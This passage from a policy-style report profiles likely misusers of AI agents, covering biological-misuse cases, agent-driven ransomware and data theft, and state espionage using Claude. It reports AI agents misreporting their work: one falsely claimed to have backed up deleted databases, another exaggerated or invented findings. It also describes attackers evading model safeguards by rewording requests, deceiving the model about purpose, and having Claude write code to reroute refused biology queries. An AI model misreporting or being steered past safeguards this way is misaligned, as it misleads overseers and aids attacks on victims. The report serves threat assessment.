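The chatbot group got further on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The chatbots were mid-2025 models, so the result is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current agent.

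Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people rely too much on hands-on skill as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the difficult chemistry needed to make a bomb, and report that even 2024 models gave accurate guidance on the virus they used as a test case. But accurate guidance doesn't guarantee success. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* observes that someone working in an improvised laboratory might not learn for weeks why an experiment had failed. An agent that could examine the results might shorten that delay, though it would depend on the person to report them properly.

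Agents would also make coordination easier. Aum needed hundreds of people, any of whom might have talked. A small group could manage with fewer helpers if agents did the planning and paperwork. An agent could also follow a tedious plan for months, which Aum's leaders couldn't, but it couldn't stop a leader like Asahara from changing the plan on a whim.

Materials, secrecy and testing would remain obstacles even with an agent far better than ChaosGPT. Someone would have to supply or make the physical parts of a weapon, and suppliers and neighbours may notice. People living near one Aum building complained about a foul smell, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Trying out a weapon also creates evidence.

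These obstacles protect much less against purely digital attacks, because someone who wants an agent to attack computer systems needs no laboratory and can practise on private copies of them. It is much less certain that such an attack could kill people on the scale Bengio has in mind.

### The biological misuse cases

Anthropic describes five cases of possible biological misuse in its September 2026 report. The users appeared to be working scientists, several of them with state support. Their research could have served medicine or weapons, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. They hid their locations to use Claude where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic withholds their names and countries.

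| Case | How far it got | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Research on making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, planned at a military institute | Beyond a funding proposal; Claude later helped edit the results | A filter blocked the original requests, then Anthropic banned the accounts |
| Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Early planning, over several weeks | Filters confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models; ban |
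| Grant application on how poxviruses evade immunity | Complete draft in about an hour | The filter allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus; Anthropic later traced the account to a reseller |
| Two projects on venoms and toxins | Substantial computer-based design work | Filters allowed most of it; Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional limits |

The bans didn't always last. In the first case, the researchers reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of scientists. The platform's operator was back within days of the ban and changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of that code because the operator had described the job as fixing excessive refusals.

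These scientists' cases are better treated as evidence of how states and research institutes obtain AI than as examples of people with apocalyptic aims. They also show why it is hard to infer intent from requests. Anthropic argues that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, since a careful user can make each request look like medical work. Some researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

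### Few people, and simpler weapons

After the Tokyo attack, several senior American officials and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits those predictions about 25 years later. Most people who could attempt a biological attack evidently don't want to. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

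People who do want to kill usually choose simpler methods, since someone with ordinary weapons and no wish to survive has little need for an elaborate plan. Anders Behring Breivik, the Norwegian bomber, praised anthrax in his manifesto, but Bleek reports no evidence that he obtained it. He killed 77 people with a bomb and guns, about six times as many as Aum Shinrikyo, a cult worth a billion dollars, killed with sarin on the Tokyo subway.

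The reply is that this record comes from a world in which mass killing takes rare skills. Suppose that one person in a million would use a weapon of mass killing, and that willingness is unrelated to skill. If the weapon requires a biology doctorate, 25 years of American graduates amount to about 250,000 people, and the expected number who are both able and willing is 0.25. If an agent gave 100 million people the ability, the expected number would be 100, and the rarity of willing people would no longer offer much protection.

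The calculation assumes that an agent supplies everything a willing person lacks. Current agents can't supply materials, and many people with a violent grievance may not persist even with good advice. The sceptics therefore have the better account of the past and probably of the near future. Their evidence will become less relevant as agents take over more of the work, especially for harms that need no physical materials.

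### Why punishment fails

Punishment is unlikely to deter these people under Becker's formula. A court can take little from someone who expects to die, and someone who believes that mass death will save the world may see an almost unlimited gain in causing it. As Bostrom argues, deterrence is inadequate against the apocalyptic residual even if every perpetrator is certain to be caught.

Aum's leaders were a partial exception, because they expected to survive and feared the police. But that fear only delayed them in 1990. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, it prompted the subway attack in 1995, after sympathizers in the armed forces warned the cult of a planned raid.

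That leaves denial, which has to make the attempt fail, because failure may not discourage people like these. One form of denial is early policing. Cult members murdered a lawyer, his wife and their baby son in 1989, before the weapons programmes began, so solving that crime quickly might have prevented the rest. Controls on dangerous materials work whether or not the buyer has an AI agent. Safeguards on closed models also help, but the first of Anthropic's cases shows that a user refused by one model can try a more permissive one, including any sufficiently capable open-weight model.

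Bostrom considers a more drastic form of denial, in which everyone wears a device that records them continuously and software alerts the police to suspicious behaviour. If it cost $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global income. He acknowledges that such surveillance could have very serious downsides, and it would be extremely useful to an abusive government. Restricting a few dangerous models and materials is far less intrusive, but it works only while they remain scarce.

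The profile separates individuals from organized groups, and the group column describes a modern equivalent of Aum. The tiers are Zhang's, and the rest is judgement based on very few cases.

| Part | Lone individual | Organized group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Tier 1–2 with finished software, rarely higher | Tier 3–4 |
| Knowledge of weapons | Usually tier 1–2; tier 4 for a rare specialist | Tier 3, uneven across fields |
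| Money | Tier 1–2 | Up to tier 5 |
| Organization | One person | Up to tier 5, with a small inner circle |
| Motive | Grievance, hatred, delusion or ideology | Apocalyptic belief |
| Attitude to harm | Wants it; may not care about surviving | Wants it for outsiders; usually expects members to survive |
| Deterrability by punishment | Very low | Low; fear of arrest may delay an attack or hasten it |
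| Deterrability by denial | Failure may not discourage them, but lack of materials or a capable model can stop them | Same, though a rich group can keep trying for years |

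## Criminal groups and lone hackers

Most cybercriminals want to make money and stay out of prison, which makes them easier to predict than people who want mass harm. Profit-seeking criminals will use an AI agent as long as it makes a crime cheaper or safer for them. A few hackers have other motives. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including users' political opinions.

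### What an agent saves

Ransomware locks a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for unlocking them. LockBit, once the best-known ransomware group, wrote the software and recruited affiliates, who broke into networks and gave the group a share of each ransom. LockBit and its nearly 200 affiliates extorted more than $500 million in over 2,500 attacks between 2020 and 2024, according to ThreatCluster's *Operation Cronos Successfully Dismantles LockBit Ransomware Group* (2026). That averages about $200,000 per attack, much of which went to the affiliates for their work.

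Agents can replace some of that labour. CraftedSignal's *Autonomous Agentic AI-Driven Enterprise Intrusion* (2026) summarizes a case from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The intruders used agents to get through a company's defences in under 10 hours, a job that would usually take a human team about two weeks.

Cheaper attacks make smaller victims worthwhile. If a victim pays a ransom $R$ with probability $p$, and the attack costs $c$, the criminal profits on average only when

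$$p \times R > c$$

If one victim in ten pays, an attack that costs $20,000 in labour is profitable only when the ransom is above $200,000. If agents cut the cost to $2,000, the ransom only has to exceed $20,000, an amount many small firms could pay.

Agents also let one person handle more victims, but the gain is smaller than the increase in speed. Suppose it takes a gang 60 hours per victim to break in and copy data, and another 40 to choose the target, negotiate and launder the money. If agents do the first part ten times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 46, so the gang can handle a little over twice as many victims. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) argue in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that logistics like negotiating and laundering matter more to most cybercrime than technical skill does, because criminals already buy or copy ready-made tools.

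Agents can also cover their own costs. A criminal who steals access to an AI service gets free computing in someone else's name and can sell the access to others. There is already a supply chain for this. Techzine describes an operation from the winter of 2025–26 in which connected groups found exposed AI services, checked that they worked and made money from them. Criminals who pay for an open-weight model instead spend very little compared with a $200,000 ransom.

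Criminals earn less when too many of them scale up the same trick. Hughes and colleagues found romance scammers complaining that victims had become warier of automated messages and that some potential victims now preferred talking to chatbots.

### From criminal chatbots to agents

In 2023, sellers on criminal forums began advertising chatbots such as WormGPT, which supposedly had no safeguards and knew a lot about hacking. A study that Hughes and colleagues cite examined 212 such services from that period and found that they ran on only eight underlying services.

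Hughes and colleagues used an archive of underground forums to study what people did with AI. They collected 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and read several thousand closely. They found plenty of curiosity about the criminal chatbots and many requests for free access, but no significant evidence that beginners had used them to produce working tools. When the apparent makers of one chatbot closed it, they admitted that it ran on a small open-weight model and that anyone could do as well or better with a jailbroken ChatGPT.

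Forum users then turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. By late 2024 this had become frustrating too, because a jailbreak usually worked for only a few days or a week.

The extortion cases of 2025 were more serious. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude did much of the technical work and helped decide which data to take and how much to demand. The same report described someone with little apparent skill who had used Claude to write ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. Unlike the chatbot sellers of 2023, these criminals used a legitimate company's agent, and it did useful work for them.

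In a second sample, which runs to July 2026, Hughes and colleagues found that forum users had adopted Claude for programming in large numbers from January, as ordinary software companies had. The forum users' agents mostly handled dull administrative jobs and ran social media bots. Many users announced they had finished a program with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

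### Three cases from 2026

The best-known cases of 2026 involved far more automation than the activity on the forums. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One suspected affiliate broke into a company that provides software over the internet and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, roughly one set a minute. Anthropic says agents did nearly all the work.

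In a different theft, an attacker stole data from thousands of customers of a software vendor. The thieves took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force the company to pay. In another breach, they went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. In between, they often gave an agent a general goal and let it examine the victim's systems, write the code it needed and keep trying. Many of these people probably didn't understand the systems they were attacking.

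The second case involved one amateur. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports on an investigation by the research group OALABS. The attacker copied a software developer's installation of Claude onto a hacked server and worked from there. The server's owner discovered him, downloaded his whole working folder and gave it to OALABS, which recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions.

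His prompts were vague, such as "recon this", and Claude filled in the rest. It also wrote a report on each successful breach, with an estimate of what the data might be worth. In all those sessions, Claude flagged only nine policy violations and OpenAI's Codex flagged one. Most of these flags came when he asked how to turn the data into money, and he usually got around them by rewording the request. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) adds that he tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency and failed.

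The third case came to light in October. The security company Symantec had put a decoy online that looked like an unprotected AI model, and that summer an agent's operators connected to it and sent their full instructions. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that these instructions described about 74 tools and allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent was supposed to find other people's exposed models, use them to plan break-ins, steal data, and install cryptocurrency-mining programs. According to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026), it would keep looking for new targets by itself in a setting its makers called "Skynet" mode.

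Many models would have been available to it. Sysdig, another security company, cites a count of about 175,000 publicly exposed servers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models. In June, Sysdig had seen an attacker use exposed models to direct an automated hacking tool.

| Case | Evidence | Still unproven | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Anthropic's investigation of activity on its own service | The link to ShinyHunters | Claude, partly through keys stolen from customers |
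| Amateur and 14 companies | Session logs, analysed by OALABS | Whether he earned anything | Claude, in stolen installations, and Codex |
| Agent that hijacks models | Instructions sent to Symantec's decoy | Whether it attacked anyone successfully | Whatever it found exposed, open-weight or commercial |

Symantec has the weakest evidence of actual harm, because the decoy didn't carry out any of the instructions, which show only what somebody wanted an agent to do. Anthropic has good evidence of what its model did, but less of what happened afterwards. For example, the suspected affiliates said they could remotely control electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

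The makers of the October agent wrote their own scaffold and the other attackers misused commercial agents, but none of them had built a model. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports on a study of logs that hackers had accidentally exposed, in which hackers of all skill levels mostly used closed models. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users considered the open models they could run themselves slower, less useful and expensive to run, which may explain this preference. The preference may change now that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, has matched Mythos 5 in hacking tests.

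Some criminals prefer a better commercial model to a free one. A Russian-speaking extortionist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and hoped to get access to an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed.

### Whether criminals want an unrestricted agent

Criminals want an agent that accepts criminal goals. Whether they also want it to act without approval depends on how much a mistake would hurt them.

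In July 2026, Sysdig described an extortion attack that Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, considers the first documented case of a language model running such an operation from start to finish. The agent broke into a company's server, recovered from a failed login in 31 seconds, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and wrote a ransom note. But a person had set up the infrastructure, obtained the first credentials and chosen the victim, according to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*.

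But the agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records by paying. The payment address in the note is also a standard example from Bitcoin documentation. Clark couldn't tell whether the operator controlled it or the model had made it up, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes an analyst who blames an unskilled human operator as much as the agent. A competent gang would have wanted someone to check that the key was saved before the agent locked anything.

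Victims pay because they expect to get their files back. Suppose 30% of them pay $200,000, so the gang averages $60,000 per attack. If victims hear that the decryption keys don't work and only 10% pay, the average falls to $20,000. An agent that caused this drop would lose the gang $40,000 in ransom, more than the $18,000 it saved in labour. Gangs that threaten to publish stolen data are less exposed to the risk of faulty keys, since they don't need a key. This may be one reason the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates could leave so much to agents.

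Cryptocurrency mining suits an unsupervised agent even better. Each hijacked machine earns little, so losing one hardly matters, and having a person approve each step would cost more than the machine is worth. The October agent was aimed at this kind of business. In general, the less each victim is worth to a criminal, the more autonomy the criminal can sensibly give an agent.

Using an AI agent can also expose a criminal's identity. Cisco Talos, which carried out the study that Axios reported, explains that commercial coding agents leave logs of prompts on the machines where people use them. The amateur with the 14 victims asked the same Claude agent to help with his CV, which contained his full name, location and education, and later confirmed his home internet address to it. The researchers believe he is a young man in Ethiopia. Running an open-weight model at home would hide the prompts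 from an AI company, but it wouldn't protect someone who leaves the logs on a stolen server.

Some users of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied also have doubts about AI. One said he wouldn't let an AI loose on his code, partly because it would use up his credits within a day. Another was reluctant to launch an AI-written attack without knowing how well it worked.

Criminal groups and lone hackers have even less reason to want an agent that nobody can switch off. The police couldn't stop such an agent, but it might also ignore its owner and keep the money or attack the wrong target. Many Russian-speaking gangs, for instance, forbid attacks on Russian organizations so that local police will leave them alone. An agent that chose its own victims could quickly break that rule.

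None of this protects other people much, because criminals care about an agent's mistakes when those mistakes lose them money or get them caught, and they accept a great deal of harm to everyone else. The JADEPUFFER agent deleted whole databases and left a comment that it had backed them up, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. So a criminal could also release an agent that gets out of control, most likely through carelessness in a cheap, high-volume business like mining.

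### How often it happens

Reports from security and AI companies, like Anthropic's September cases, show what can happen but not how often, though people who assess criminals often treat them as a count of incidents. Hughes and colleagues add that security vendors have an incentive to present a small experiment as a major trend, because they sell protection against it.

Large numbers in such reports often include activity other than AI agents. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests, but most were searches for AI models, attempts to use stolen keys, or probes for exposed files. The agent's instructions arrived in one request. Techzine reports 35,000 "attack sessions" on decoys, an average of 972 a day. About 20 automated scanners, each trying 50 times a day, could produce that daily average.

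News coverage adds to the confusion, since several outlets may retell one investigation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* is a useful summary, but it repeats Anthropic's figures on the login tokens without independently confirming them.

A rise in reports may not mean a rise in crime. If investigators find 1% of 1,000 cases one year and 5% of 400 cases the next, reports double from 10 to 20 while crime falls by 60%. Companies have only recently started looking for malicious agents, so their detection is probably improving quickly.

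In their forum study, by contrast, Hughes and colleagues found no evidence up to July 2026 of a major disruption on the hacking side of cybercrime, and almost no market for agents that would run criminal businesses. They argue that if such agents worked well, people would be selling them and writing guides to them, as they have with earlier tools. They advise policymakers not to panic.

This study is also incomplete, because it covers forums that anyone can join and misses invitation-only groups and successful criminals who keep quiet. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates could have done everything Anthropic describes without posting about it. The two kinds of evidence are consistent if a small number of capable criminals use agents heavily and most of the rest use AI for ordinary programming. Insurance claims and ransom payments would better indicate whether total harm is rising, although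 neither usually shows whether an agent was involved.

### Arrests, safe havens and recovery times

Police can badly damage a criminal group even if they arrest few of its members. In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI, Europol and other agencies seized LockBit's servers and website in Operation Cronos. They also used the group's records to expose affiliates, so that criminals would no longer trust LockBit to protect them.

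LockBit had a new website within a week and claimed that little had changed, but Trend Micro found that its later activity didn't support this. The group evidently found it much harder to regain trust than to replace its servers. It announced a new version of its software in December 2024, but Arete, a company that helps victims of such attacks, saw no incidents involving that version in 2025. Another version appeared in September 2025, about 19 months after the raid, and Arete thought it too early to tell whether the group would become consistently active again.

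The effect on ransomware as a whole is less clear. Computer Weekly's *A landscape forever altered?* (2025) describes a lasting impact on the ransomware economy. Recorded Future (2025) reports that ransomware adapted and grew despite further police pressure, though rivalries between groups also increased. Affiliates who leave one group can join another, so a raid may destroy a group's brand without stopping many of the people who worked under it.

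A criminal's chance of being arrested depends heavily on where he lives. Police arrested people in Poland and Ukraine as part of the operation against LockBit, but the man whom Britain and the United States named as its leader in May 2024 is Russian, and Russia doesn't extradite its citizens. By contrast, Moroccan police arrested a French member of ShinyHunters in 2022, and an American court sentenced him to three years in prison in January 2024, though people using the group's name carried on. The likelihood of arrest deters criminals more than the length of the sentence does, so a safe haven weakens deterrence more than a lenient court would.

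Some criminals also seem to be poor judges of what they will earn. The National Crime Agency found that 114 of LockBit's 194 affiliates paid to join but never made any money from it. People hoping for a large payout may overestimate the gain from crime as well as underestimate the chance of arrest, so Becker's formula probably overstates how easily they can be deterred.

Police succeeded against LockBit by spreading distrust among its affiliates. That method may work less well against a person who uses agents in place of affiliates, because they have fewer accomplices to distrust and fewer who might talk to the police. But working alone has disadvantages. The amateur uploaded his CV and had no accomplice to warn him against it. He also depended on stolen access, and the market for it is full of fraud. Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to "Claude", secretly gave customers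 a different model and stole their login details. Police could try to spread distrust among buyers and sellers of AI access too.

Defenders can make attacks harder and less profitable without finding the criminal. The JADEPUFFER agent relied on old flaws and an unchanged default setting, so routine maintenance would have stopped much of the attack. Good backups reduce what criminals earn from locking files, and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze payments. These measures work whether the attacker is a person or an agent, and regardless of which model the agent uses.

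The evidence on model safeguards is mixed. Ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions didn't stop the amateur, who described his work as security testing. But Hughes and colleagues found that safeguards make crime slower and more expensive, enough to discourage people from building a large business around a jailbreak. A safeguard that fails against a persistent person may still deter hundreds of casual ones. The OALABS researchers oppose broader refusals because they think these would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to a less restrictive model. Anthropic can also ban an account based on a pattern across many requests, instead of judging each one in isolation.

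The profile below separates lone hackers from organized groups because a group has more to invest and more people who might betray it. The tiers come from Zhang, and the other entries are judgements based mainly on cases that companies chose to publish.

| Part | Lone hacker | Organized criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Tier 1–3; an agent can supply tier 3 work | Tier 3, sometimes tier 4 |
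| Money | Tier 1–2, plus whatever computing can be stolen | Tier 3–5 |
| Organization | One person | Tier 1–3 at the core; affiliates can take it to tier 5 |
| Motive | Money, sometimes politics or status | Money |
| Attitude to harm | Wants the victim's money or data; accepts wider damage | Same, but avoids damage that reduces payments or attracts the police |
| Attitude to losing control of an agent | Often hasn't considered it | Sees it as a business risk; may accept it in cheap, high-volume crime |
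| Deterrability by punishment | Moderate if careless and within reach of the police, otherwise low | Low for leaders in a safe haven, moderate for affiliates elsewhere |
| Deterrability by denial | Moderate; bans and basic security stop many, but access to another model is easy to find | Moderate; well-maintained systems and blocked payments cut profits, but the group can choose other victims |

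## States

A government can outspend almost any other builder of AI agents, it can make its own use of them legal, and no police force can arrest it. Some governments want agents that act faster and with fewer restrictions than cautious labs will accept, often because they expect a rival to have such agents, though hardly any government wants an agent that escapes human control.

### What states can obtain

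Nearly all the companies that train the leading models are in the United States and China, and American export controls on chips limit which other countries could train their own. Even the American and Chinese governments depend mostly on private companies for their models.

Many more states can adapt an open-weight model. In 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Sciences, described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built from Meta's Llama. Meta's terms forbade military use, but it couldn't take the weights back. At $100 per chip per day, running an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro on the 38 or so H100s needed to hold it would cost about $1.4 million a year, less than the price of a modern tank. Governments would probably find it harder to recruit skilled staff than to find the money.

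A state without such staff can rent a closed model, hire a contractor or steal access. Better-equipped states do this too. Both of the espionage operations described below used Claude, although China and Russia, the suspected sponsors, could each have run an open-weight model on their own machines. Presumably Claude was better at the work, and the hackers either didn't mind leaving their prompts with an American company or didn't expect anyone to look. A profile should therefore record how a particular agency gets access to a model, as well as the best option available to its country.

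### Why a state might remove limits, and why it might keep them

Speed is the reason officials give most openly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wrote in a memo of 9 January 2026 that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment means how reliably a model pursues what people intend. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release. He created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles.

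Agents also let an intelligence service pursue more targets, since it always has more possible targets than trained hackers. They may also make its operations easier to deny. Investigators often identify a group by its custom tools, working hours and habits, and an agent that runs on open weights and uses public tools may show few of these. Operations are much harder to deny when the agent runs on a closed model, because the developer can keep a record of everything the agent did.

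Fear of a rival may be the strongest motive. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of American military networks, called the ways an adversary could use cyber agents "mind-boggling in terms of the complexity" (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*). In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of an AI. They contrast this with the limit of about three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times higher.

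Governments also have selfish reasons for caution. An unreliable weapon can kill the soldiers who deploy it. An agent that misreads a rival's move and responds within seconds could start a conflict before any official hears about it. Even a simple program can spread beyond its makers' control. In 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It spread around the world, did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate, and hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

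Agents can also be a weak point in a state's own defences. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, Lawrence (2026) quotes an American army official who worries about having "a bunch of agents roaming around" that adversaries could attack. All these dangers fall partly on the state that builds the agent. A government therefore has good reason to keep the limits that protect its own forces, but much less reason to keep those that protect foreigners.

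### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of suspected state spying with an AI agent. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002 using Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Smith (2025), in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*, reports that the company had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

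The group had built a framework that split each operation into small technical tasks and assigned them to several copies of Claude. The group also deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself, at a peak rate of several requests per second.

People chose the targets and had to approve the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. These approvals took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If each run lasts two and a half hours and needs six minutes of a person's attention, one operator could in principle supervise 25 runs at once.

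Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The group's operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. After collecting what it wanted, the group apparently handed its access to other teams.

Outside experts challenged the report almost immediately. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers doubts about the 90% figure, and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes disagreement over how autonomous the operation was. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone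 with dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. Critics also complained that the report gave defenders too little information they could use.

LeCun's accusation is about Anthropic's motives and isn't evidence that its account is wrong. The doubts about the figure are more useful, because the share of the work an agent does is a poor measure of its autonomy. A simple program that tries a million passwords also does over 99% of the work. A better measure is which decisions the agent could make without a person, and GTG-1002's operators kept the most important decisions for themselves. The complaint about evidence is also fair. Anthropic published no technical traces that other investigators could look for, so outsiders had to take the attribution and the percentages largely on trust.

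### GTG-20006

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a second group, GTG-20006, and links it to Russian espionage. One operator spoke Russian, and the evidence fits public reports that connect the group to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for hackers the American and British governments say are part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

The group targeted more than 20 organizations, including some it had only planned to attack or had studied from outside. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and they included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies. The hackers were particularly interested in drone technology. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. They also took more than 300,000 national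 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

Agents did much of the work at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also watched for signs that security products had detected the group's tools, and rebuilt any that had been detected. A spy service would value this automation because it reduces the time spent without a working tool. To use invented figures, suppose a tool works for 60 days before defenders detect it. If replacing it by hand takes 30 days, the group has a working tool two-thirds of the time. If agents can replace it in a day, that rises to 98%. Anthropic thinks such automation could, at least in theory, let capable attackers change their tools faster than defenders can detect them.

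| | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected sponsor | China | Russia |
| When | Detected September 2025 | Between December 2025 and August 2026 |
| Targets | About 30 organizations; a handful of confirmed break-ins | More than 20 organizations, not all of them breached |
| What people did | Chose targets, approved the main steps, checked the model's findings | Chose targets, directed parts of the break-ins, reviewed the stolen data; mostly adjusted the automated workflows |
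| Evidence others can check | Very little | Technical traces, and a Microsoft report on one of the group's methods |

Neither group gave its agents complete freedom, but the operators seem to have shifted from approving individual steps towards maintaining the system that carried them out. Two cases are too few to establish a trend among states, especially since both come from one company's records of its own service.

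### Military programmes

Hegseth's January memo started seven projects. One, Agent Network, covers agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain runs from finding a target to attacking it). Another, Enterprise Agents, is for office work. A third, Swarm Forge, brings combat units and technology companies together to try new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Hegseth asked for a first demonstration of each project within six months. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reported the launch of Agent Network on 26 June, about two weeks before that deadline.

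The same week, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described a tool that proposes targets and noted continuing concerns about how to govern such agents. If a tool only proposes targets, a commander still makes the decision. But a commander under fire who receives new options every few seconds may not examine them much more closely than Claude Code's users examined its requests, 97% of which they approved.

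Agents for defending networks have more freedom to act. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the army's Project Griffin, which aims to use agents that read data from network sensors and respond to intruders automatically. It also reports that by October an army task force had "mapped out" a Cyber Protection Team composed entirely of agents, though this plan is some way from a working team. These agents would act without approval, but on the army's own networks and for a narrow purpose, so they wouldn't be unrestricted in the sense used here.

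People also use "autonomous" for drones that fly themselves, which may not contain a language model. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 30 September that Hegseth had announced a new command for military drone operations. Two months later, the command's organization was still unsettled, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for settling it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). An assessor shouldn't count the command as evidence of unrestricted AI agents without knowing what software the drones run.

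China reveals far less about its programmes. Its military writers have discussed "intelligentized" warfare for years, and in February 2025 the state arms company Norinco presented a vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's models and could, according to the company, support troops in combat by itself. A manufacturer's demonstration is weak evidence of what the army has in service. ChatBIT is better documented, but it answered questions rather than acting as an agent. China may well have a close counterpart to Agent Network, and American officials have reason to plan as if it does. Chinese officials can draw the same conclusion about the United States from Hegseth's memo.

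### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US defence department demanded fewer restrictions than a cautious lab would accept. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the department were already looser before the dispute than those for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025 the department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

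| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording in all the department's AI contracts within 180 days |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth tells military contractors to stop doing business with the company |
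| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| 27 August | The San Francisco court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The Washington appeals court rules 2–1 for the department |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person. He also argued that surveillance law hadn't kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

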